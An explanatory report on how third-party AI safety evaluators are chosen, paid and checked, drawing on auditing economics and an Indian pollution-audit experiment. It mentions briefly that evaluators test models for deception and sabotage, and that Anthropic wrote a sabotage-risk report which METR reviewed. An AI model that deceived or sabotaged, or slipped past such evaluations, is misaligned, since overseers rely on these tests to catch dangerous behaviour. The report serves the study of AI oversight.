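# Market structure and incentives for third-party AI safety evaluators and auditors

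## What third-party evaluators and auditors of AI do, and why their incentives matter

A third-party evaluator or auditor of artificial intelligence is an outside organisation that tests an AI model, or checks its developer's claims about it, on behalf of customers, investors, insurers, governments and the public, who cannot do so themselves. Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, built by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Evaluators test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it tends to deceive its users. The developer usually chooses the evaluator and decides what it may see, and often pays for the work. An arrangement in which the audited company chooses and pays its own auditor is usually called auditee-pays. Accounting firms and credit rating agencies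 have worked this way for decades, and their failures are one reason to ask when the arrangement produces honest and competent work.

### Evaluation, audit and certification

An evaluation is a test or study of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or cannot do because of its safeguards. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, two non-profits, METR and SecureBio, tested the model. METR measured its "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. SecureBio ran its Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives both as examples of independent evaluation.

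An audit checks a company's claims, systems or practices against a stated standard and reaches a conclusion that others can rely on. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a survey and proposal by writers from more than twenty organisations, argues that frontier AI auditing, as it strictly defines the term, did not yet exist at the end of 2025. It counts one case as an early audit, at its lowest level of assurance. Anthropic had written a report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and METR reviewed the company's method, test results, descriptions of safeguards and information on how it deployed the models.

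Buck, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research who writes on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes between outsiders who generate new facts, such as by testing a model for dangerous capabilities, and those who analyse evidence that others have gathered, such as by reviewing a sabotage report. Buck doubts that one organisation should do both, since the skills differ, and complains that papers such as *Frontier AI Auditing* conflate them. The distinction also affects trust, because a second laboratory can in principle rerun a test, but readers have to take on faith a judgement based on confidential documents.

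Certification adds a formal certificate to a successful audit. The established examples in the AI industry come from ordinary information security. Companies can be certified against ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. In SOC 2, an accounting firm reports on a company's controls over its customers' data. Brundage and colleagues describe both as mature and widely adopted, and some leading AI developers hire conventional auditors for SOC 2. Outside scrutiny of dangers specific to AI, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), is far less developed.

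### First, second and third parties

ISO (2020), the international standards body, classifies checks by the interest of whoever carries them out. In a first-party check, the provider checks its own product, as OpenAI does when it tests its models under its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal safety policy. In a second-party check, the checker has a user's interest in the product, like a bank that tries out a chatbot before buying it. In a third-party check, the checker is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product. METR and SecureBio claim this status. ISO adds that an outside consultant who acts for the provider and under its control is still doing first-party work. By that definition, some of what developers call third-party assessment is first-party. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, lists adding capacity when a developer's staff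 are short of time or expertise as one function of outside assessors.

Scholars of algorithm auditing often define third-party auditors as those the audited company has not hired. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls a hired auditor "external" and reserves "third-party" for those the company has not hired, such as regulators and journalists. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) goes further and classes all contractors, including the Big Four accounting firms, as second parties. Under this definition, an evaluator under contract to OpenAI is not a third party. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) also notes unease about treating paid consultants as third parties.

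ISO's approach is easier to work with because its definition does not assume what effect payment has. Under this approach, a third party is an organisation that is neither the developer nor its customer and has no stake in the verdict. Evidence is needed to determine whether an evaluator can have no stake in the verdict while the developer pays it or controls its access.

### Why outsiders, and why hiring one is not enough

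A developer knows more about its models than anyone else because it holds the training records and employs the people who have seen the models' faults. It also benefits from a favorable evaluation, since a bad one can delay a release. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. Buyers who cannot tell careful developers from careless ones will not pay extra for care, so a careless developer can make the same claims as a careful rival without the expense.

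Publishing everything would not solve this problem, because some details are trade secrets and others would help attackers, such as exactly how a model might assist a chemical attack. An outsider bound by a confidentiality agreement can read the private material and publish only the conclusion. In one analysis, METR read the unredacted version of a safety document and could then tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable.

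Outside evaluators have changed what developers do. According to Brundage and colleagues, testing by the British and American government institutes found problems that developers fixed before release. OpenAI reports another case involving gpt-oss, its open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. The company trained a version to be harmful, to see how dangerous an attacker could make the model in biology or hacking, and asked outsiders to review the method. It changed the final training procedure on their advice, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it rejected the rest. This account comes from OpenAI itself, but it is fairly specific.

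Hiring an outside evaluator, however, means having to trust a second party. A reader who cannot check the developer usually cannot check the evaluator either, and the evaluator has reasons to keep the developer content. Brundage and colleagues point out that even when an evaluator's fee does not depend on the result, the evaluator may expect future work or continued access to depend on it. METR wrote in a disclosure, quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that its work with unreleased models and its free use of computing power "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies", although it takes no other payment from them.

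Even an honest evaluator can produce a poor evaluation if it has little bargaining power. NPR, citing SecureBio's own disclosure, reports that SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its September 2026 release but received four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. A shorter test finds less, and the public may easily take a report that found little as reassurance. This can lead to a false pass, a report that a company or product meets the standard when it does not. Auditor shopping can also lead to a false pass, because a developer that dislikes one evaluator's findings can choose a more lenient evaluator next time.

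### Who does the work

Brundage and colleagues estimate that, at the end of 2025, non-profits and government institutes together had only a few hundred people working full-time on frontier AI safety evaluation.

Non-profit evaluators usually specialise. METR, with roughly 21 to 50 staff, is known for its work on autonomous capabilities, Apollo Research (15 to 20) for tests of deception, and SecureBio for biology. For-profit testing firms, such as Irregular, sell similar services, often in computer security. An evaluator's competence matters as much as its honesty. For example, OpenAI, which uses Irregular to test its models, reported in 2026 that a mistake in the set-up of one of Irregular's tests had given models access to the public internet.

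Accounting and consulting firms have audit experience and large staffs, and they often have other business with the same client. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership in which Accenture would evaluate Anthropic from the inside. Accenture also helps Anthropic promote its products to companies, and NPR found that neither firm's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest.

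Government institutes do not need developers' money, but without a legal mandate they too depend on developers' cooperation. The UK AI Security Institute reported over 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding; the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has substantially less. Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a ten-member group founded in November 2024 that now publishes guidance for evaluators in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

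### Six questions about an audit market

Six questions describe any market for audits, whether the auditor examines a company's accounts, a factory's emissions or an AI model:

1. Who selects the auditor?
2. Who pays?
3. Who writes the standard?
4. Who checks the auditor?
5. Who sees the result?
6. Who bears the cost of a false pass?

Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025, most voluntary evaluators of frontier models had the same access as an ordinary user, sending queries and reading answers. A few saw more, such as a model's written reasoning or a version without its safeguards. Tests often lasted only days and seldom more than a few weeks, and each covered one version of a product that its developer kept changing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly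 before release, which is too late for harm that a model does inside the company during development. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer for months, arrived only in the autumn of 2026, and researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) already find their access too narrow.

Developers chose their evaluators. OpenAI says it invites outside experts, and the Frontier Model Forum says developers decide when and how deeply to engage them. Developers could also forgo outside evaluation. OpenAI and Anthropic had standing relationships with evaluators, Google DeepMind often left its evaluators unnamed, and Meta, Mistral and xAI took part unevenly. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside test of a Chinese system before its release.

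Funding came from philanthropy and from the developers. OpenAI offers to compensate all its assessors with fees or free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on results. Some assessors decline the compensation. Early access probably still benefits a grant-funded evaluator somewhat as a fee would, because it lets the evaluator do the work that donors want to fund. Evaluators vary in how much they depend on developers, though. Buck writes that Redwood could survive losing its official relationships with developers.

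Evaluators had no common standard for judging results. They used different threat models and scoring rules, and often did not state what counted as a dangerous capability or a pass. The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, SecureBio, RAND and five other organisations founded in December 2025, recommends AEF-1, but that standard covers the conditions of an evaluation (time, access, conflicts of interest) and does not define an acceptable level of risk. Developers have since offered their own rules. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), for example, recommends how outsiders should design their tests. Evaluators and the developers whose models they test are therefore writing much of the rulebook for evaluations.

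No organization had the job of checking the evaluators. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board oversees the auditors of listed companies, and Brundage and colleagues want an equivalent for AI. In the meantime, someone else could repeat part of an evaluator's work, which is called a back-check. But unpublished prompts, undocumented settings and models that change mid-test make this nearly impossible for an outsider.

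The developer saw the full result and decided how much of it to make public. It typically published a summary in the system card, the report that accompanies a new model, and sometimes left out the evaluator's name. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 require the evaluator to get written approval before publishing. They treat unreleased models, their outputs, the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the agreement as confidential. Another excerpt exempts non-commercial research on publicly released versions, but not on the earlier versions that a pre-release evaluator tests. OpenAI says that it reviews for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published reports after such a review. Outsiders cannot know what any unpublished reports would have contained.

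If an evaluator wrongly passed a system, most of the harm would fall on users and bystanders. The developer would risk lawsuits and lost customers, while the evaluator would mainly risk its reputation. Responsibility was also hard to assign because many evaluations gave no verdict. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) argues that an effective external audit has to reach an outcome that others can act on, such as pass or fail. In AI evaluations, the outside evaluator usually supplied a measurement, and the developer drew the conclusion and decided whether to release the system.

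Whether an auditor in such a market does honest and competent work depends on four conditions. The first is who selects and pays the auditor, since an auditor who needs the client's goodwill has a reason to be lenient. The second is clear and strict rules, because under a vague standard a lenient auditor can pass anything without stating a falsehood. The third is timely feedback, because errors damage an auditor's reputation only if they come to light. The fourth is the absence of other conflicts of interest, which can bias an auditor for or against the developer. Many AI experts own shares in the companies they might audit. On the other side, Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement much concerned with the dangers of AI. That bias would more likely produce undue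 alarm than a false pass.

Most of the evidence on these conditions comes from outside AI. Economists have modelled when a paid auditor gains by telling the truth. Controlled experiments have changed who hires and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues cite one such experiment, on pollution auditors in India, but find few tests of alternatives to having the audited organisation pay. Other studies examine services and inspections that governments have handed to private providers. Credit rating and financial audit provide the longest record of auditors paid by their clients. The evidence from AI itself so far consists mainly of the contracts, laws and pledges of 2025 and 2026.

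## Economic models of when a paid auditor tells the truth

An auditor that finds its client short of the standard can report the failure and perhaps lose the client, or issue a false pass and risk being caught. Economists have modelled this choice since the early 1980s, mostly for accountants and credit rating agencies. The models differ a good deal, but most compare these two risks in some form.

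### When a false pass pays

An auditor that cares only about money does better with a false pass when

s × R > q × L

Here s is the chance that an honest failing report loses the client, and R is the total profit the auditor expects from that client's future business, discounted to present value. The chance that someone discovers a false pass is q, and L is what the auditor would then lose in damages, fines and other business. The left side is the expected cost of honesty and the right side is the expected cost of lying.

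In an invented example, a client brings the auditor $2 million a year in profit. At a 10% discount rate, that profit is worth $20 million today if it continues forever. If an honest failing report loses the client half the time, it costs the auditor $10 million on average. If being caught hiding the failure would cost $100 million, the auditor gains by telling the truth only when the chance of being caught is above 10%.

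The table changes one thing at a time in this example. All the figures are invented.

| Change | Term that moves | Honesty pays if the chance of exposure is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10% |
| Someone other than the client appoints the auditor, so a failing report rarely loses the client | s falls from 0.5 to 0.1 | 2% |
| A rotation rule makes the auditor leave after two more years | R falls from $20m to $3.5m | 1.7% |
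| The auditor also sells the client advice, at a margin of $3m a year | R rises from $20m to $50m | 25% |
| A new liability law doubles the cost of exposure | L rises from $100m to $200m | 5% |

Back-checks directly raise q, the chance that a false pass is exposed. If an inspector repeated one audit in five and always spotted a false pass, q would be at least 20%, twice the 10% needed in the original example.

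q depends partly on events outside the auditor's control. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2012) models a rating agency assessing an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad. A good investment never defaults, and a bad one defaults with probability p. The agency's analysis is correct with probability e. Investors can discover a lie only if the investment defaults, and they then ignore the agency's future ratings. An agency that privately sees a bad result but publishes a good one is therefore exposed with probability e × p. If the analysis is right 80% of the time and bad investments default 20% of the time, that probability is 16%, and it falls to 8% if an economic boom halves the default rate. The auditor in the first example would be honest in ordinary years and lie in the boom, even though its character and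 contract stayed the same.

The same model includes a harsher payment arrangement, in which the issuer (the company selling the investment) sees the proposed rating first and pays only if it wants the rating published. The issuer never wants a bad rating, so the agency earns nothing by honestly giving one. The agency inflates the rating whenever its fee exceeds the expected loss from damage to its reputation. Better analysis makes inflation more likely to be exposed, but it can also make a good rating worth more to investors who trust it, so it does not necessarily prevent inflation.

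### Many clients or few

DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, gave the best-known account of what an auditor stands to lose by lying. An incumbent auditor earns more from a client than a newcomer would, because it already knows the books and the client would find switching expensive. Economists call this extra profit a client-specific quasi-rent. The client can use it to pressure the auditor, because dismissal would end that profit. But an auditor with many clients puts the quasi-rents from all of them at risk when it lies for one, so they work like a bond that it forfeits if caught.

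Suppose an auditor has N equally valuable clients and would lose them all if exposed. L is then N × R, and a false pass is profitable only if q is below s/N. With s at 0.5, an auditor with one client is honest only if the chance of exposure is above 50%. The threshold falls to 10% with five clients, as in the first example, and to 1% with fifty. It does not depend on R, so if lost business is the only punishment, a rule that makes every engagement shorter or less profitable will not make auditors more honest. Such a rule reduces the loss from exposure in the same proportion as the gain from a false pass. The rotation rule in the table looks so effective only because the table holds L fixed.

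DeAngelo concluded that the size of an audit firm is a reasonable proxy for the quality of its audits, but critics have objected on several grounds. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, treats the spread of fee income across clients as the key factor, and a large firm's income may not be well spread. If one client supplies 40% of an auditor's profit, the threshold in the example is 20%, however many people the firm employs. The people who decide may also have narrower interests than the firm, since a partner in a small local office can depend on a client that supplies little of the worldwide firm's income. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2010), in *Audit Office Size, Audit Quality, and Audit Pricing*, studied American companies from 2000 to 2005 and found that the size of the local office mattered for audit quality even after accounting for the size of the firm.

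The bond also works only if the auditor has profits to lose when it is exposed. Free entry would compete those profits away, so some barrier to entry must keep fees above cost. But if barriers leave only three or four large auditors, clients that want to leave a disgraced one have few alternatives.

A more basic problem is that DeAngelo's argument assumes an auditor exposed as lenient will lose its other clients. Clients will leave if they are paying for a report that investors believe. But a client that mainly wants an easy pass may be drawn to an auditor known to be lenient, at least until the public or a regulator stops accepting its reports.

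This arithmetic is unfavourable to frontier AI evaluators. In the example, an evaluator that depends equally on three developers has an incentive to tell the truth only if the chance of a false report being exposed is at least about 17%, however many staff it has. Work for governments, insurers or business customers would lower that threshold.

### Shopping among honest auditors

A pass can be misleading even when the auditor is honest. In a 2009 model of inflated credit ratings by the economists Skreta and Veldkamp, every agency gives its unbiased opinion, but the issuer can collect several opinions and publish the one it likes best. Published ratings are therefore too high on average, even though each agency's errors average out to zero.

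The bias grows with the number of verdicts a developer can choose from. Suppose each verdict equals the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error. The higher of two verdicts then exceeds the true value by an average of 0.56 standard deviations, the highest of three by 0.85, and the highest of ten by 1.54. In a hypothetical case, a system needs 70 points to pass a safety evaluation, its true score is 68, and each evaluator's error has a standard deviation of 5 points. One evaluator would pass it 34% of the time. A developer that can try two evaluators and publish the better result would get a pass 57% of the time, rising to 72% with three.

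The bias grows in proportion to the error. If the standard deviation in the example were 10 points, the best of three would overstate the system by about 8.5 points rather than 4.2. Skreta and Veldkamp used this relationship to explain why credit ratings seem to have become inflated long after issuers began paying for them in the 1970s. Upgrades had long been more common than downgrades, which would be unlikely if ratings had started out too high. They argue that agencies mostly agree on simple assets, so an issuer gains little by buying a second opinion. As assets became more complex, agencies' opinions diverged and shopping for the best rating became profitable. AI evaluators use different threat models and scoring rules, which probably widens the spread of their verdicts in the same way.

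The result assumes that readers do not know how many verdicts the developer collected and that the evaluators' errors are independent. A reader who knew that a score was the best of three could subtract the expected bias, so a public register that listed each evaluation before it started would remove much of the developer's advantage. If evaluators share methods, their errors are correlated, and the bias is multiplied by √(1 − r), where r is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.75, the bias halves. However, evaluators with the same methods may all miss the same fault.

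A well-documented case of AI developers publishing only their best scores comes from Chatbot Arena, a popularity ranking rather than a safety evaluation, in which users choose which of two anonymous answers they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a small group of developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period it covered. In the paper's simulation, testing ten versions raised the highest score by about 100 points. A real experiment on the site also produced gains when the versions were identical or nearly so, which rules out the explanation that the developer had simply found its best model. The same statistics apply when a developer shops among evaluators instead of among its own models.

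Outsiders can partly correct for such selection even without the developer's help. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) tests whether a published lead would hold if the developer had secretly picked the best of k models. The result depends on the assumed k and on how strongly the models' scores are correlated. Failing the test does not prove that the lead is false or that anyone tested models in secret.

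### Whether competition helps

Economists disagree about whether more auditors make for better audits, and the disagreement comes down to their assumptions.

*Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal more. In the model, a seller knows the quality of its product and buyers do not. A certifier can discover the quality and commits in advance to a rule about what it will reveal. If there is only one certifier, its most profitable rule is to reveal only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard. Buyers assume the worst about any product without a certificate, so nearly every seller will pay for one, and the certifier earns more by selling many certificates than by making each one informative. A rival can draw away the best sellers by offering a more detailed report that lets them stand out. The next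 best sellers then follow, and buyers can end up learning the quality of every product.

Bolton and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, a second agency mainly gives the issuer a second chance at a good rating. Suppose each agency is honest, and its assessment is right 80% of the time. A bad investment gets a good rating from a single agency 20% of the time, but from at least one of two independent agencies 36% of the time. The issuer publishes the good rating and suppresses the bad one. Sophisticated investors account for this, but trusting investors, who take ratings at face value, overpay. If both market structures produce honest ratings, a single agency is better for the economy than two.

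The results differ because the models allow different behavior. In Lizzeri's model, certifiers must follow their own disclosure rules, so they cannot lie, and buyers draw the right conclusion from a missing certificate. In *The Credit Ratings Game*, agencies can lie, issuers can suppress a rating after seeing it, and some investors take ratings at face value. If every investor were sophisticated, issuers would stop shopping for ratings. So competition among evaluators probably helps when all results come out and readers interpret them well, but it probably hurts when developers choose which results to publish.

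Even in the pessimistic model, honesty matters more than the number of agencies. Two honest agencies do better than one that inflates ratings, and an agency that always inflates them leaves the economy worse off than having no agency. Competition can encourage honesty by reducing what each agency can charge for a good rating, and therefore the reward for lying. But it also reduces the future profits that a liar would lose. When Bolton and colleagues calculate the reputation cost from future profits in a two-period version, these effects cancel out, and a single agency again does better than two. They acknowledge that a longer-running version might behave differently.

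In the model, a rating agency no longer gains by inflating ratings if the issuer pays before the agency starts work. The issuer can still bury a bad rating, so the agency must also publish every rating that an issuer has paid for. An agency that has already been paid has little reason to work hard, and it will do the minimum if nobody can observe the quality of its analysis, so someone has to oversee its methods. Alternatively, a rule could require issuers to buy ratings from both agencies in the model, which would end inflation and ratings shopping while keeping the extra information from a second rating.

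Competing certifiers may also choose different standards. *Competition in Certification Markets* (Fazeli, 2019) describes a model in which one certifier sets a high standard and its rival sets the minimum. This does little damage if buyers can tell the certifiers apart, because a seller's choice of certifier is then informative. If all certificates look alike to the public, the lenient certifier benefits from the strict one's credibility. Hidden rejections add to the problem. Bolton and colleagues describe a model by Farhi, Lerner and Tirole in which sellers apply first to a strict certifier and, if it rejects them without disclosing it, move on to an easier one.

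Stahl and Strausz (2017) also make a case for letting sellers, rather than buyers, pay for certification. If a seller could have bought a certificate and did not, other people can infer that it has something to hide, whereas they learn nothing about the product when a buyer chooses not to buy one. A certifier that sells to buyers also has a perverse incentive to keep the market opaque, since buyers who already understand a product do not need its services. The argument depends on sellers knowing their own quality and on buyers noticing when a certificate is missing. At the end of 2025, AI developers took part in outside evaluation so unevenly that a missing report could mean a bad result, a hurried release or indifference.

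How much a certifier should reveal also depends on whether quality is fixed. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) observes that when quality is fixed, Lizzeri's result holds even if bribery is possible, because nobody bribes a certifier that reveals almost nothing. But if producers can improve their products, the certifier has to reveal something to give them a reason to invest. The safety of an AI system depends heavily on how much its developer spends on safety, so a pass that almost everyone gets would remove one of the reasons to spend.

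### Collusion, second auditors and rewards

In another family of models, the auditor and the company it inspects can make a deal hidden from whoever relies on the audit. In Jean Tirole's 1986 model, a principal, such as an owner or regulator, employs a supervisor to watch an agent. If an honest report of a failure would cost the agent $30 million, the agent will pay the supervisor up to $30 million to suppress it. To keep the supervisor honest, the principal has to offer at least as much for reporting the failure.

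Heavy penalties are less effective than they look. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) shows that raising the punishment for a manager also raises the bribe the manager may offer the auditor, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent. The largest possible punishment is therefore undesirable in this model, even if auditing costs nothing. Auditors are still useful, but only when they have good information and the manager has a lot to lose. A law that fined AI developers for failing an audit but let them choose the auditor would make a false pass worth more to them.

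The model assumes that internal auditors cost nothing but may collude, while external auditors cost money and never do. Because it assumes the external auditors' honesty, it provides no evidence that hired outsiders are honest. In a market where the auditee pays, the evaluator that the developer hires resembles the model's internal auditor. An auditor who rechecks that evaluator's work for someone other than the developer is closer to the external one.

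Rewarding auditors for honesty is expensive when most of them would be honest anyway. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) models a principal that cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones, so it has to pay both for refusing bribes. Sometimes the principal does better to accept a little collusion and save the money. This matters for AI, where many evaluators appear to do the work out of conviction.

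Using a second auditor to keep the first one honest can be cheaper. The principal sends the second auditor on randomly chosen occasions, without telling the first auditor when. If the chance of a second visit is 20% and exposure would cost the first auditor $100 million, it will want at least $20 million to lie. Even a corruptible second auditor will contradict a false report if the reward for doing so is larger than what the developer would pay it to keep quiet. The scheme weakens if the two auditors can find each other and agree to share the bribe, and it is no use if both depend on the developer for access.

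Rewarding an auditor for catching violations can also make them less frequent, even where harsher penalties would not. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) shows this with a game in which one player solves a task and an auditor decides whether to check the work. Suppose a careful check costs the auditor $100,000 and catching a violation earns it $1 million. Checking is worthwhile only if the chance of finding a violation is at least 10%. If violations fall below that rate, the auditor stops checking and they rise again, so the game settles at 10%. Doubling the penalty for violators does not change this rate, because the threat of a check deters more and the auditor therefore checks less often. Game theorists call this the paradox of penalties. Doubling the auditor's reward halves the violation rate to 5%.

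The paradox disappears if the inspector can commit to a fixed rate of checks and keep to it even after finding nothing. If the inspector cannot, paying a separate auditor by results may restore the threat of inspection, but it also creates more opportunities for collusion. Payment by results also gives the auditor a reason to invent failures, so someone would have to recheck the failing reports as well as the passing ones.

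### How well the models fit AI evaluation

Several formal models from 2026 deal with AI directly, but they mostly leave out the developer's power to choose its evaluator. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) works out how often to audit and how severely to punish when the principal does the auditing itself, and leaves noisy or partial verification for later research. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models an auditor that checks whether an AI company has removed people's data from a trained model as the law requires. The company decides how thoroughly to delete the data and the auditor decides how hard to look, without seeing each other's choices. The paper assumes the auditor knows the relevant characteristics of the trained model, which is more than evaluators of frontier AI usually know.

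*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) includes bribery in its model of a system for vetting "skills", add-on packages that extend what an AI agent can do. Auditors post a deposit and vote on whether a package is malicious, and those who vote against the final verdict lose money. In a simulation of 600 rounds, each with 5 auditors drawn from a pool of 20 that included 5 malicious ones, the malicious auditors steadily lost their deposits and reputation. Honest voting is the only stable strategy in the paper's game, largely because the model assumes that most auditors are honest and that the bribe is smaller than the penalty. Those assumptions may be reasonable for a small software package, but the developer of a frontier model has far more at stake in the verdict, and there is no pool of twenty interchangeable evaluators to draw from.

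Two other works model conditions closer to the actual market. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) allows for audits that are ceremonial or captured by the company. In its model, such audits contribute little, and the outcome depends on independence, access, publication rights and enforcement. However, the model has a single vendor and no passage of time, so it cannot represent shopping or a reputation built over years. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates a market in which an evaluator charges for each submission and sells early access, while developers submit many versions and keep the best. It examines whether this diverts money towards the most aggressive submitters at consumers' expense. Its comparison uses a small sample, so it mainly illustrates the mechanism rather than measuring it.

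The older models fit AI well in some respects. Bolton and colleagues assume that the issuer sees the rating before deciding whether to publish it. OpenAI is in much the same position, since its published contract excerpts require evaluators to get its written approval before publishing. The assumption that some readers take ratings on trust also fits, because few members of the public can judge a test for biological risk.

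The models need more adjustment where they assume that the auditor is paid in money. For a grant-funded evaluator such as METR, R is mainly the value of continued access to unreleased models. The standard remedy of paying in advance is hard to apply here, because a developer cannot provide next year's access today. A contract or law that guaranteed access for several years, whatever the evaluator found, would have the same effect. An evaluator that could manage without the developers, as Buck says Redwood could, already has a low R.

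The right-hand side of the condition fits AI evaluation less well. When a bond defaults, everyone learns that something was wrong with it. An AI system that an evaluator wrongly cleared may cause no visible harm for years, or cause harm that nobody traces back to the evaluation, so q may be very low. An evaluator can also be lenient without stating anything false, by choosing an easier test or wording a finding gently, which is hard to expose as a lie. In the models of Lizzeri and of Stahl and Strausz, the seller knows its own quality. But a developer often does not know what its model can do until someone tests it, so a developer that avoids an evaluation may be avoiding the knowledge as much as concealing it.

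Motives other than profit affect both sides. An evaluator who took the job to prevent a catastrophe will mind giving a false pass even if no one discovers it, which adds a term to the right-hand side that does not depend on q. But the same evaluator may believe that keeping access to the developer will do more good than one harsh report. Losing access would then mean losing the chance to prevent later harm, so the evaluator's sense of mission also makes R larger.

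## Controlled experiments that changed who hires and pays the auditor

Economic models can show when an auditor gains by lying, but measuring how often auditors lie requires independently checking their work. The best such measurements come from the Indian state of Gujarat, where four economists and the state's pollution regulator ran two audit markets side by side for two years. In one, factories hired and paid their own auditors, as usual. In the other, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and rechecked part of their work. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors in the second market wrongly passed far fewer factories.

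### The audit market before the experiment

Gujarat's High Court introduced environmental audits in 1996 because inspections by the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, were failing to enforce pollution limits. A factory with a high potential to pollute had to hire an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases. The auditor reported to the factory and to the Board, which could fine or close a factory that broke the rules.

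The court had tried to limit the conflict of interest. Audit teams needed qualified staff and a new certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. Gujarat's system still worked badly despite this licensing, rotation and penalty for false reports. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable, and the regulator's review of them was mostly a formality.

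Audit prices also indicated that many auditors were skipping some of the measurements. Plants that chose their own auditor paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480 at the time), but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. An auditor that did all the work would have had to charge more for a report its client might not like.

### What the researchers changed

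The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For the audit years 2009 and 2010, the researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to the reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one.

Each plant in the reformed group had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random. The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to pay for the measurements and leave a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges were not allowed to audit plants of this class, so they were not competing with the auditors they checked.

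In the second year, the researchers added a bonus for accuracy. They compared each auditor's readings with the back-checks and paid the more accurate half 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter of auditors received 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

In terms of the truth-telling condition, an auditor who honestly reported a failure no longer risked losing the client's business, and a false pass was more likely to be discovered. A 20% back-check rate is also a stronger deterrent than it may appear. If an auditor visits ten plants three times a year and each visit has an independent 20% chance of a back-check, the chance of getting through the year without one is about 0.1%. A single mismatch proves little because emissions vary from day to day, but chance cannot easily explain readings that are nearly always too low.

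Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors of those plants did not know their work might be rechecked, and the results did not affect their pay. These checks showed how accurate ordinary audits were.

### Readings just below the limit

The clearest evidence of false reporting concerns particulates, the fine solid and liquid matter in chimney gases. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, but the back-checks showed that 59% did.

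The auditors' readings also bunched just below the limit. Between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself lay 73% of their readings but only 19% of the back-checks, the rest of which were spread widely on both sides of that range. Accurate readings could bunch there if plants spent only enough on pollution control to comply narrowly, or if a regulator under industry influence set the limit where most plants could just meet it. But the back-checks would then have bunched there too, since the colleges measured the same pollutants at the same points with the same methods.

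Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a narrow pass by default was cheaper than taking a proper sample. Many of the false readings were therefore probably invented, rather than real measurements adjusted downwards.

Under the old system, auditors reported that nearly 85% of readings across all pollutants met the legal limits, but 56% of the back-check readings did. About 29% of readings were therefore false passes.

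### The effect on reports and pollution

The reforms cut false passes by about 80%, from 29% of readings to about 5%. They also reduced the average understatement of pollution by about 70%. Some false reporting continued. In the reformed group, 39% of the auditors' particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that plants in the reformed group also polluted less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of this difference came from water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower. The difference in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

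The size of the effect is easier to judge for a single pollutant, such as biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic pollution in water. Among plants whose waste water received no further treatment elsewhere, it averaged 191 milligrams per litre, with a standard deviation of 203, against a legal limit of 30. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the limit itself but would still leave the average plant at about 148.

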